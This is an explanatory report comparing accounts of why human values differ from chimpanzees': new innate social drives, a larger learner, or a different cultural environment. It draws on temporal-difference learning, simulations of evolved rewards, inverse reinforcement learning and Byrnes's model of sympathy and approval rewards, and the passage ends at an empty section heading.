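# Why human values differ from those of other primates: new evolved motives or a larger learner in a different environment

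## The question and the ideas it needs

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives and want many of the same things. Both seek sweet food, avoid pain, make friends and compete for rank. But people also want things that other apes show little sign of wanting. For example, many people give blood or money to strangers they will never meet, often with nobody watching. Chimpanzees share some food within their own group, mostly with relatives and allies, and rarely give anything to an outsider.

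The contrast starts in infancy. Cerrito, Burkart and van Schaik (2026) report in *Reading hominin life history in fossil bones and teeth* that women in nearly all forager societies nurse one another's babies, which no great ape does. Human mothers also receive food from other people, especially men and grandmothers, while ape mothers feed themselves.

Human values may differ from those of other primates because evolution added new motives to the human brain. Or people may have kept roughly the same motives as their ape ancestors and come to want different things because they learn more, and in a very different world.

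### Two meanings of "values"

The word "values" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean everything a person wants or prefers, or what they would name if asked about their deepest values, perhaps after time to reflect. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, drew this distinction in an online discussion, *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?*

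Byrnes tested the word "values" on the example of two brothers who are addicted to cigarettes and want to quit. One quits, and the other smokes until he dies. The brothers' values are the same if judged by what they endorse, but seem opposite if judged by what they do. The first meaning includes both the craving and the wish to be rid of it, because each brother has both wants.

Only the first meaning allows a direct comparison with apes. A researcher can watch what a chimpanzee works for, what it avoids and which of two options it picks, and can give a child or an adult much the same test, but can't ask a chimpanzee what principles it holds. Someone who says "humans value fairness and chimpanzees don't" can therefore easily be comparing what people say with what apes do. Because many people who praise generosity keep their money, a fair comparison has to use behavior for both humans and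 apes.

Apes may be unable to have values in the second sense. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts that people learn largely by absorbing language, and that low-level rewards then help connect these concepts to behaviour. If so, an animal without language lacks the concepts that make up these values. The essay is speculative, and its author calls it "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects".

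Endorsed values still matter to this question because they can change what people do, and they can change quickly. Another participant in the discussion with Byrnes gave the example of religious tolerance. In the participant's admittedly simplified account, many Western countries came to value tolerance as a way out of bitter religious conflict in which each side had at first hoped to crush the other. Such a shift takes centuries at most, far too little time for a new evolved motive to explain it.

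### Dates, brains and childhoods

Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, estimate that the human and chimpanzee lineages split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. The review *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* lists estimates ranging from 5 to 10.6 million years. Both lineages have kept evolving since the split, so a living chimpanzee is a poor stand-in for the common ancestor. Where the two species differ, the chimpanzee line may be the one that changed.

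*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives the average braincase volume as 405 ml for chimpanzees and 1,330 ml for living humans, a ratio of about 3.3. Volume is a crude guide to what a brain can do. The same paper gives 1,499 ml for *Homo sapiens* in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, so human brains have shrunk since then. Tattersall and his colleagues take this shrinkage as a sign that modern human thinking departed from the long trend towards bigger brains, probably because of the invention of language.

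Human brains also take longer to grow than chimpanzee brains. According to *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, chimpanzees reach adult brain size between the ages of two and five. Older studies found that human brains reach 90 to 100% of adult size by five to seven, but more extensive scans now put the peak in total volume at about twelve.

Human children are weaned earlier than chimpanzees but depend on others for food for longer. Forager mothers wean their infants at about two and a half, which is early for an ape. *Sex differences in health burdens across the lifespan in wild chimpanzees* gives three to five years for chimpanzees. Chimpanzees find all their own food by the age of five, according to *The importance of elders*, although many go on travelling with their mothers until about ten. Human children need other people to feed them until about eight, and even then they don't get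 all their own food. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* describes a standard model in which each child needs extra food from others for up to twenty years. Forager women first give birth at about nineteen, compared with ten to fifteen for other great apes.

These facts are connected, which makes it hard to isolate a cause. Cerrito and colleagues think the best explanation for slow human development is the large adult brain, which takes a long time to mature. Food from other people helps keep the slow-growing child alive. An ordinary human and an ordinary chimpanzee therefore differ in brain size, in the time available for learning and in the company they keep when young.

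### How a reward becomes a want

In this report, the *reward function* is the evolved brain machinery that marks some events as good or bad and so drives learning. It consists of *innate drives*, such as aversion to pain or attraction to friendly contact. A *learned value* is something an individual has come to want through experience.

Take a small girl who makes friends with the boy next door, and suppose that a friendly smile is innately rewarding to her. The first time he visits she expects nothing in particular, and his smile comes as a pleasant surprise. The size of the surprise is the *reward prediction error*, which Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, define as the difference between expected and experienced value. Temporal-difference learning, a method that AI researchers also use to train machines, computes the error at every step:

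δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at time step t. V(sₜ) is the learner's current estimate of all the reward still to come from that situation, with later rewards counting for less. The reward that arrives on the way to the next situation is rₜ₊₁. The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. What comes out is δₜ (delta), the prediction error. The learner then corrects its old estimate by some fraction α (alpha) of the error:

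V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

Suppose that each visit goes the same way: the doorbell rings, the boy appears, he smiles. Let the smile be worth 1, set γ to 0.9 and α to 0.5, and start every estimate at zero. (The numbers are invented.)

| Visit | Error when the boy appears | Error when he smiles | Value of the doorbell afterwards | Value of the boy's presence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
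| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After many | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first visit, only the smile produces an error, which raises the value of the boy's presence. On the second, his appearance produces an error before he smiles, because a situation now worth 0.5 has followed one worth nothing. That error raises the value of the doorbell. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* offers the intuition that if value suddenly jumps, and the jump was predictable, then the earlier situations were undervalued. Learning can therefore link events far apart in time while comparing only neighbouring moments. After many visits, the smile no longer surprises the girl, and she is happy when the bell rings. If the postman is at the door instead, the error is −0.9 and the bell loses some of its value.

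The formula sets the size of the correction, but it doesn't determine *which* of the many things in the girl's head the correction should strengthen. Before the smile, she had decided to invite the boy over, told him a joke and put on her red boots. *Credit assignment* is the process by which a reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that the learner judges to have led to it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) of a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives a similar example. A friend's smile strengthens thoughts such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke, which leaves a lasting pull towards friendship in similar situations.

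The girl now wants the boy's company, and may well want it even on a day when he is ill and not smiling at anyone. Her genome specified at most that smiles feel good, and she learned from experience to want his company. What she learns to value also depends greatly on how well she understands what happened. A learner that can represent "I cheered him up" can credit the good feeling to cheering him up, while a learner aware only of the doorstep and his face cannot.

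The best evidence on how closely real brains follow this scheme comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain, whose bursts of firing look much like δ. Dudhabhate and Costa call the link one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, "although not without controversy". Dopamine neurons vary, and *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* notes a continuing debate over how far the match extends. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, identified a dopamine signal that tracks how unexpected an action was, regardless of its value. Some habits may therefore develop through repetition without reward. Temporal-difference learning is a good model of one way wants form, but it is probably not a complete account of how they form.

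### A part that learns and a part that supplies the drives

The smile counted as good to the girl before she had learned anything about it, so some part of her brain must have marked it as good without learning. An essay in Asterisk describes how Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems on this basis. The *learning subsystem* consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how they will turn out, and it does very little that is useful at birth. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genome. It runs the reflexes an animal needs from the start, and it generates the rewards and other signals that shape what the learning subsystem learns.

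On this account, those signals include rewards for play, exploration and social bonding as well as food and warmth, and in humans they also draw attention to faces and voices. They differ by species. The essay argues that this is why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another, even though the learning parts of their brains have largely the same structure. This explanation is plausible for squirrels, but it is disputed for two apes whose lineages split a few million years ago.

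The steering subsystem has its own simple senses. For example, the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, detects movement, faces and threats without needing the cortex to process them first. But the subsystem has no concept of a "colleague" or a "friend", let alone a "stranger in need". Any theory in which concern for such people is innate must explain how fixed circuits could respond to concepts that each person has to learn.

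The border between the two parts is uncertain. *Shard Theory*, an overview of Pope and Turner's ideas, uses a simpler division than Byrnes does, with hardwired reward circuitry below the cortex and the trained model in the neocortex. Byrnes's learning subsystem also includes the striatum and the cerebellum, which lie outside the neocortex. The essay in Asterisk acknowledges that steering regions can rewire themselves to some extent, that other regions such as the pallidum contribute to steering, and that the theory is "far from validated in its details". As some support for the theory, it cites a 2023 finding by Fei Chen and colleagues that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types sits in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where one would expect to find a lot of special-purpose machinery. Innate motives need not be present at birth, since sexual motivation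 rises at puberty.

We can ask why human values differ from those of other primates without settling most of these disputes. We need only assume that some brain machinery marks events as good or bad without having to learn to, while other machinery changes with experience.

### Three answers

The first answer is that evolution gave humans new innate drives that make things like another person's relief or approval rewarding in a way they are not for a chimpanzee.

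The second explanation is that humans kept largely the same drives, but their bigger brains and longer childhoods allowed them to learn new wants, such as concern for people they had never met, from old rewards.

The third explanation is that the main difference is the cultural environment, where children grow up with language, praise, punishment, stories and institutions that no young ape encounters.

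New motives and a larger learner in a different environment could both explain part of the difference. A modest new drive to attend to other people could make a large learner much better at absorbing culture, and culture could in turn give an advantage to children who had the drive. Some cases fall between the two explanations. If humans have a stronger version of a drive that chimpanzees share, for example, the reward function has changed, but nothing in it is strictly new. The useful disagreement is over how much each factor contributes, and to which values.

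AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, ask this question because training an AI system also combines a learner, a source of reward and experience. If human kindness depends on specific evolved drives, researchers may have to work out how those drives function and build something similar. They could rely more on the choice of training experience if kindness instead grows from simple rewards in the right surroundings.

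## How rewards, learning and surroundings combine to form values

The girl who befriended the boy next door came to want his company because smiles felt good to her, she could learn what led to them, and a boy lived next door. If any one of these had been different, her wants would have been different. If smiles had not felt good, she would have cared no more about his visits than about the postman's. If she had been unable to link the doorbell to what followed it, its sound would not have pleased her. If no one had lived next door, she might have spent her time with a dog instead and come to want the company of dogs.

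Learned values are in this sense the output of three inputs:

learned values = f(reward function, learner, environment)

The *learner* is the parts of the brain that change with experience. Learners differ in *scale*, meaning how many neurons they have, how much they remember and how long they keep learning. The *environment* is everything an individual encounters in its lifetime, including other people, language and institutions.

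Rewards, learning and surroundings each affect values in ways that depend on the other two. For example, a drive that makes approval feel good has little effect where nobody shows approval. Human values therefore can't be divided into a percentage from each input, just as a field's area can't be divided into a part from its length and a part from its width. But two fields can differ in area only because one is longer, so it still makes sense to ask which input accounts for the difference between human and chimpanzee values.

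### Three learners and a shared meal

In this example with invented numbers, an animal that gives away part of its meal immediately loses 1 unit of reward. The animal that eats the food is then friendly to the giver, which gives the giver 0.3 units at each of the next 20 time steps, or 6 in total. For simplicity, later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

Suppose three learners face this choice. The *short-sighted* learner credits an action only with what happens at the next step, and the *far-sighted* learner credits it with what happens over all 20 steps. The *sympathetic* learner also looks only one step ahead, but it has an extra innate drive that makes another animal's meal worth 1.2 to it.

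| Learner | Value of sharing with friendly treatment | Value of sharing without it, after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −1 + 0.3 = −0.7 | −1 |
| Far-sighted | −1 + (20 × 0.3) = +5 | −1 |
| Sympathetic | −1 + 0.3 + 1.2 = +0.5 | −1 + 1.2 = +0.2 |

The short-sighted learner values sharing at −0.7 and avoids it, while the far-sighted learner values it at +5 and seeks it out. Both have the same reward function and live in the same world, so the whole difference comes from the learner. Much less foresight than the far-sighted learner has is enough to make sharing attractive. A learner that credits three steps values sharing at −0.1, and one that credits four values it at +0.2.

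The environment can also make sharing worthwhile. If the short-sighted learner lives in a household where an adult praises it as soon as it shares, and the praise is worth 1.2, then sharing is worth +0.5, the same as for the sympathetic learner. But praise still depends on a drive. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that all of an animal's reward signals come from inside the animal. An adult's kind words are a reward only if something in the child's brain marks them as good, or if the child has learned that they lead to something its brain marks as good.

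The right-hand column of the table shows what happens when the friendly treatment stops. Only the sympathetic learner keeps sharing, because the other animal's meal is itself a reward. The far-sighted learner stops eventually, but not at once. If it corrects half of its error each time it shares and gets nothing back, its value for sharing falls from 5 to 2, then to 0.5, then to −0.25, so it gives away three meals before it stops. If it corrects only a tenth of the error each time, it gives away eighteen. An experimenter who watched it for an afternoon could easily mistake this learned behavior for an innate drive.

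The opposite mistake is also possible. If the sympathetic learner's drive were worth 0.8 instead of 1.2, the learner would share in the friendly world (+0.1) and stop in the unfriendly one (−0.2). An animal that stops helping when helping is no longer rewarded may still have an innate concern for others that is too weak to outweigh what the animal loses by helping.

Psychologists once tested curiosity in much the same way. Clark Hull's influential theory held that animals have a few innate drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, and learn all their other wants from these. As Singh and colleagues recount, the theory had difficulty explaining exploration. Hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. A learned reward stops motivating an animal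 unless the original reward keeps following it, but animals go on exploring without one. Children also explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn that exploring brings rewards. Most psychologists concluded that the urge to explore is innate. Researchers can likewise ask how early concern for others appears and whether it lasts when it brings nothing in return.

### How evolution might choose the rewards

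The sympathetic learner's 1.2 was assumed, but in a real species natural selection would have to produce it, and computer simulations give some idea of when that is likely.

Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that an animal needs a way to evaluate whether a change in its behaviour is an improvement in order to learn. If it learned how to evaluate its behaviour, it would need another evaluation to guide that learning, and so on without end. At least one way of evaluating behaviour must therefore exist before any learning starts.

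Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, used simulated evolution to search for this starting point. Each of their simulated animals had two evolved neural networks. One chose the animal's actions, and the other evaluated the results to train the first. Natural selection was the only feedback on whether an evaluating network was any good. Learning and evolution together were more successful than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. As Batali and Grundy note, this was a fairly easy test of whether rewards can evolve, because the evaluating network received signals for the animal's health and energy, which also determined which animals died and which reproduced.

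Batali and Grundy made the problem harder by using agents that could not directly sense what mattered for reproduction, although their worlds had only sixteen situations and four actions. In some of these worlds, the agents still evolved fairly accurate evaluations, but with systematic distortions. Many of these distortions were useful because they made the right behaviour more likely or easier to learn.

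In some of Batali and Grundy's simulations, behaviour that early generations had to learn became increasingly innate in later ones. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin had suggested in 1896 how this could happen. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive, and selection then favours those that need less learning to acquire it. If motives evolved in a similar way, human ancestors could first have learned to value a stranger's goodwill because they were good learners, and their descendants could later have evolved a drive for it. The larger learner and the new drive would then be two stages of the same history. However, the simulation results depended heavily on the details of the worlds and the networks.

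Singh and colleagues wanted to know which reward function evolution *should* favour. They defined the best one as

r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here r is a candidate reward function, and h is the life history that results when a particular learner uses r in an environment drawn at random from some range. F(h) is the fitness of that life, a stand-in for reproductive success, and E[ ] is the average over many lives. The best reward function, r*, is the one with the highest average fitness. Because h depends on both the learner and the range of environments, a change in either can change which reward function is best.

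In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues put a learner in a six-by-six grid with two boxes in the corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the learner opened the box and ate at the next step. Fitness was the amount of food eaten. They tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one rewarded the learner when a box was half open as well as when it ate, even though opening a box adds nothing to fitness by itself.

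In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the learner's life. A learner with the best reward function played with the boxes anyway and learned its way around, so it was ready when food appeared. Some other reward functions led the learner to open boxes even more often, but it then failed to take the time to eat.

In this experiment, evolution accounted for what the environments had in common, and learning for what differed between them. Every environment had boxes that the learner had to open, so it made sense for the reward function to favour opening them. The boxes were in different places in each environment, so each learner had to find out where they were. If human motives follow the same pattern, one would expect innate drives to cover things that were constant across ancestral environments, such as friendly faces or the need for allies, and learning to cover things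 that vary, such as religions, currencies and political causes.

The second experiment shows how much the best reward function depends on the learner's weaknesses. A simulated bird searched three short corridors for a worm. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could see a worm only when standing on it, and had no memory of where it had looked since its last meal. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about 1 worm in a life of 10,000 steps, because it kept expecting food where it had found food before and got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function gave a small weight to eating and a large one to doing things the bird hadn't done recently, and with it the bird ate about 409. This second reward, which looks like curiosity, made up for the bird's poor memory, and Singh and colleagues conclude that compensating for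 the learner's limits is a major function of such rewards in general.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this directly by changing the learner's scale. They used the same corridors but let the bird see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan, from zero to nine. At each depth they searched for the best mix of rewards for eating and for novelty. The novelty reward didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all, since it acted at random whatever it valued, or one that could plan eight or more steps, since that was enough to reach any worm. At depths in between, the novelty reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning.

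Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again, which let them compare a better motive with a better learner. Over the long run, a bird that moved at random ate about 6 worms per thousand steps, and the bird with the best mix of rewards ate about 75. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked, and so didn't need the novelty reward, ate about 115. In this simulation, adding a new drive helped a limited learner a lot, but making the learner less limited helped more.

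The sharing example works the same way. Suppose that only the loss of the food and the friendly treatment affect reproduction. In the friendly world, an innate reward for seeing another animal eat makes the short-sighted learner share, and it gains 5 each time. The far-sighted learner already shares, so the drive adds nothing. In a world where nobody returns a kindness, an animal with the same drive loses 1 each time it shares. Natural selection would favour the drive only where sharing usually brought a net gain and the animals couldn't see far enough ahead to share without it.

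These results give some support to the idea of a larger learner with the old motives, because the better the learner, the less it gains from extra drives. But an innate drive might still help humans, because the benefits of a good reputation may arrive years after a kind act, which is far ahead even for a human brain. A larger learner may also make a new drive useful, since a drive to care whether others eat does nothing for an animal that can't notice their meals or work out how to provide them. Larger learners and new innate drives could therefore have evolved together, and nobody knows whether human ancestors learned too poorly to use such drives, well enough to benefit from them, or so well that they didn't need them.

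Singh, Sorg and their colleagues chose the ingredients of the reward function in advance, so their searches could only find the best way to combine them. A simple circuit can easily detect that a worm has been eaten or that an action has not been tried recently. Detecting another person's relief is much harder, and researchers dispute both whether a genome could attach a reward to it and whether a capable learner would come to care about it by default.

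### Why watching behaviour isn't enough

Researchers could try to infer what humans and chimpanzees each find rewarding from how they behave. AI researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and finds behaviour that earns them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, partly as a way to find out what a natural system is optimising.

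The trouble is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The sharing example shows why. Write the value of sharing as

V = −c + Hf + m

where c is the cost of the food, H is the number of steps the learner credits, f is the friendly treatment per step and m is any innate reward for another's meal. An observer who sees an animal share learns only that V is greater than zero. A large H, a large f and a large m would each be enough, and these correspond roughly to the three answers about human values. Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions under which a given way of behaving is the best possible. That set always includes a useless member: if every outcome is worth zero, then no behaviour is better than any other, and everything an animal does is optimal.

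Experiments can narrow the set. If a researcher stops the friendly treatment and the animal still shares after it has had time to relearn, then m must be greater than c. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch generalized this idea to learners whose choices are partly random in a known way. They showed that an observer can recover the reward function by watching a learner pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future. This helps studies of a single species more than comparisons between two, because researchers comparing a child with a chimpanzee are trying to find out whether they pursue the same rewards and so can't assume that they do.

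Even within one species the method assumes that the observer knows how the animal turns its wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns rewards into behaviour, with all its biases and mistakes. The observer knows the behaviour π perfectly and has to find a pair for which

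p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into that behaviour. Their one-line proof chooses a planner that ignores the rewards and always produces the behaviour. So a chimpanzee that keeps its food could want nothing and act on reflex, could want to do exactly what it does, or could want to give all its food away but plan so badly that it always does the opposite.

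Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest story that fits the behaviour doesn't rule out the silly ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. The silly stories are among the shortest, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of an animal with sensible wants and particular weaknesses takes a longer program. An account in which the animal wants the opposite of what the realistic account says it wants, and always does the opposite of what it wants, is about as short as the realistic one. The argument isn't conclusive, since program length depends on the programming language and nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language. But anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain why the sensible account should be shorter.

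An animal's behaviour often doesn't show whether it lacks a motive or lacks understanding. Suppose a chimpanzee could pull a rope that delivers food to its neighbour, and doesn't. It may not care whether the neighbour eats, or it may care a little but not have grasped that the rope feeds the neighbour. In the first case, it differs from a child who pulls the rope in its reward function. In the second, it differs in its ability to learn. Watching the chimpanzee ignore the rope many more times won't show which explanation is right.

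Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about rewards or planning that they can't get from behaviour alone. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and often agree on who is being irrational. Researchers who study apes make a similar assumption after checking that an animal will pull a rope to feed itself. If it does, they assume that it understands the apparatus and that its failure to feed a neighbour has another cause. This is reasonable but could be wrong, because understanding how to feed oneself with the rope may be easier than understanding how to feed another.

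Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, notes that it is still hard to identify the rewards behind behaviour in complex real settings, partly because goals change as the environment does. But the theorem applies to an observer who sees only behaviour. Biologists can also study which brain circuits respond to another animal's distress, which genes affect those circuits, and how a want develops from infancy. That evidence needs interpretation too, but it can distinguish between explanations that predict the same choices.

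### What the three answers predict

To tell whether concern for others is an evolved motive or a learned one, it helps to know whether a child shows it before anyone has had much chance to reward it, and whether it grows in step with the child's general ability to learn. The age at which a motive appears is weaker evidence by itself, because innate motives can appear late and a fast learner can acquire new ones early.

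Raising an ape in a human home changes its environment but not its genes. If the ape grew up with human-like values, that would be strong evidence for culture. Failure would tell us less, because either the ape's drives or its learning ability could be holding it back. Comparing related species helps separate these two explanations. If two species have brains of similar size but treat strangers very differently, brain size is unlikely to be the cause.

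Brains and genes provide the most direct evidence, but small changes in them are easy to miss. A slightly stronger response to friendly contact might take only a few genetic changes affecting the hypothalamus or brainstem, while a cortex three times the size is easy to see on a brain scan. Finding more differences in the cortex therefore doesn't show that the drives stayed the same.

The table takes each answer in its pure form. A mixture would predict something in between.

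| Evidence | New innate drives | A larger learner with the old drives | A different cultural environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early development | Concern for others appears in all societies, before children have had much reward for it | Concern for others grows along with memory, foresight and general learning ability | Concern for others follows the praise, stories and rules a child meets, and differs between societies |
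| Changes in rearing | Apes raised by people still lack the human motives; neglected children keep the drives, even if they express them poorly | Apes raised by people change only as far as their learning ability allows | Apes raised by people move well towards human values; children raised very differently come to want different things |
| Helping that brings no reward | Helping continues after the helper has learned that nothing will come back, if the drive outweighs the cost | Helping fades as the helper relearns, though perhaps slowly | Helping lasts while the community goes on approving of it, and fades in one that doesn't |
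| Related species | Species with similar brains can differ sharply in how they treat others | Species with larger brains and longer learning periods have more human-like values | Groups of the same species differ according to their traditions |
| Brains and genes | Changes appear in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and the chemical signals they use | Changes appear mainly in the size of the cortex and the timing of its growth | Values change over generations without any matching genetic change |

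## The case for new evolved social motives

Byrnes is quite sure that the desire to be liked is innate. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he points out that small children crave admiration even when it makes no visible difference to their lives. Adults do too. Byrnes would be happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thinks well of him than that some obscure official does, even if the official could do far more for him.

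This desire seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies a lot from person to person, and some psychopaths seem to lack it altogether. Byrnes thinks an innate drive would show this pattern, since people also differ in how sensitive they are to pain, but differ much less in useful habits that anyone can learn, such as scratching an itch with their fingernails.

None of this is conclusive, because learning might explain some of it too. By the time a child craves admiration, pleased adults have fed and cuddled her thousands of times, so she may have learned to value their pleasure. People might want Tom Hanks's good opinion because the good opinion of famous people is usually worth having. Psychopaths are harder to explain this way, because some of them learn as well as anyone else and grew up in the same culture.

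Innate drives can make up for a learner's limits, as curiosity did for the simulated bird. Byrnes thinks a drive to be liked does the same for people, who often fail to do what they know is good for them. People who can't feel pain, for example because of leprosy, are often careless about injuries even though they know how the injuries will harm them later. A drive to be liked would help as pain does, by making people act before they have worked out why they should.

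### Attaching a drive to another person's feelings

Suppose the girl hears from her neighbour's mother that the boy cried because he missed her party. She feels bad even though she didn't see him cry. Her steering subsystem, the mostly fixed circuitry that supplies her drives, has responded to the news. But her understanding of the news is a pattern of activity in her cortex, built from what she has learned about boys, parties and crying. Another child would store the same fact in different neurons, so the genome can't specify a connection from those particular neurons to a drive.

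Saying that she learned the connection doesn't explain it, because learning needs a signal that marks the correct response, and something has to produce that signal. Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*. The "symbols" are learned concepts, and "grounding" one means connecting it to the innate reaction it should set off. He acknowledges that a critic could take the problem as a reason to reject his view that the brain learns its concepts from scratch.

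In at least one case, animals clearly attach a drive to something they have learned. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling imprints on an object, nearly always its mother but occasionally a boot or a box, and then follows it. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector for mother-like objects trains a small learning circuit during those hours, and that the training then stops permanently. After that, the circuit responds to one particular goose. The genome specifies the pathway that carries the circuit's output, so a drive to stay close can be wired to it in advance. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and admits that he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply.

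A friend's feelings are harder to detect than a mother's shape because eyes and ears can't sense them directly. Byrnes gives his solution in the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), first published in 2024 and since revised.

It starts with crude detectors in the brainstem. Some respond to things like scuttling spiders, and Byrnes argues that nearly all animals also have detectors for their own species. In humans, these respond to faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. They set off the *social attention reflex*, a brief, involuntary shift of attention towards the other person.

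With detectors alone, the girl would not react to news of someone out of sight. Byrnes therefore adds *short-term predictors*, small learning circuits that he places mostly in the amygdala and nearby regions. Each learns which concepts tend to accompany a particular innate reaction, and can then trigger that reaction by itself. This is why people get nervous when told there is a spider behind them. In the same way, just thinking about the boy can trigger the girl's social attention reflex.

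One type of predictor, which Byrnes calls an *interoceptive concept finder*, learns about the girl's own feelings. Interoception is the sense of the body's internal state. When the girl notices that she is pleased, the concept of pleasure is active in her cortex while a pleasure signal is active in her steering subsystem, and the predictor learns to associate the two. It learns only while she is paying attention to her own body. When she reads about a furious pirate, the concept of fury is active although she is calm, and a predictor that kept learning would begin to lose the link between that concept and the fury signal.

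The boy comes to the door and grins. The reflex draws the girl's attention to him and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body. Her concepts of feelings are then no longer tied to her own state, so the one that best fits what she sees becomes active. This is the concept of pleasure, because she has learned from her own experience that smiling goes with pleasure. The predictor then sends out its pleasure signal.

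Byrnes proposes a gate that lets this signal reach the social circuits only while the reflex is active, when the signal carries information about how someone else seems to feel. Her steering subsystem can therefore respond to the boy's pleasure without containing any concept of a boy.

On this account, innate social drives can respond to what other people feel, but not directly to what they see or think. When the boy looks at a saxophone, for example, a drive can't respond directly to what he sees, because no innate signal corresponds to saxophones. Byrnes also doubts that people mainly rely on innate responses to particular facial expressions, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

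One objection is that sympathy might arise without this machinery in any brain that can represent other people, because the thought of someone else getting punched overlaps with the thought of getting punched oneself. Byrnes agrees that the thoughts overlap, but thinks ordinary learning would soon remove the effects. When the girl sees the boy take a punch, she may flinch, but nothing then hurts her, so she would gradually learn not to flinch. In Byrnes's design, the predictor doesn't learn while her attention is on someone else, so her sympathy survives. If he is wrong about how fast ordinary learning would erase sympathy, a capable learner could have it without any special circuit.

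Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, and somewhat less confident about the gate. He calls the particular drives he builds from them "oversimplified at best".

### Sympathy reward and approval reward

The next part of the theory converts another person's feelings into a reward. Byrnes calls it the *compassion/spite circuit*. He describes it in words and diagrams, but a simple version is

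r = a × f × p

Here r is the reward, and p is how pleased the other person seems, which is negative if they seem unhappy. The number f ranges from positive for a friend to negative for an enemy. The number a is the size of the girl's momentary arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake in dealing with this person.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boy falls off his bicycle, so p is −0.8. If the girl counts him as a friend (f = 0.5) and he matters to her (a = 1), she gets a reward of −0.4 and wants to help him. If he is a bully whom she hates (f = −0.5), the reward is +0.4 and she enjoys seeing him fall. If he is a friendly acquaintance who matters little to her (a = 0.1), the reward is only −0.04.

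Byrnes thinks f depends on many things, probably including whether good things tend to happen when the person is around. A new acquaintance who shares food with the girl when she is hungry therefore becomes more of a friend.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four groups, according to whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you:

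| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy reward*: it feels good when a friend is happy and bad when a friend suffers | *Approval reward*: it feels good when a friend is pleased with you and bad when a friend is displeased |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude reward*: it feels good when an enemy suffers | *Provocation reward*: it feels good to pick a fight with an enemy |

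The circuit cannot detect what the other person is thinking about. Approval is especially rewarding because of its timing. The social attention reflex is strongest when someone looks you in the eye, walks up to you or says hello, and at those moments they are usually thinking about you. Their pleasure is therefore most rewarding when you are the cause of it, and through credit assignment people learn to want others to be pleased with *them*.

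If Byrnes is right, one circuit could make some people mainly compassionate and others mainly eager for praise. A woman who hardly notices people across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact would get most of her social rewards while others were thinking about her. She would come to care more about their approval than their welfare.

Sympathy reward doesn't always lead to kindness. Someone who feels bad about a friend's suffering can relieve the feeling by helping, but also by looking away or deciding that the friend is really fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking than that they look away. He explains this partly by approval reward, since people enjoy thinking of themselves as the sort of person who helps.

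### Pride, norms and reputation

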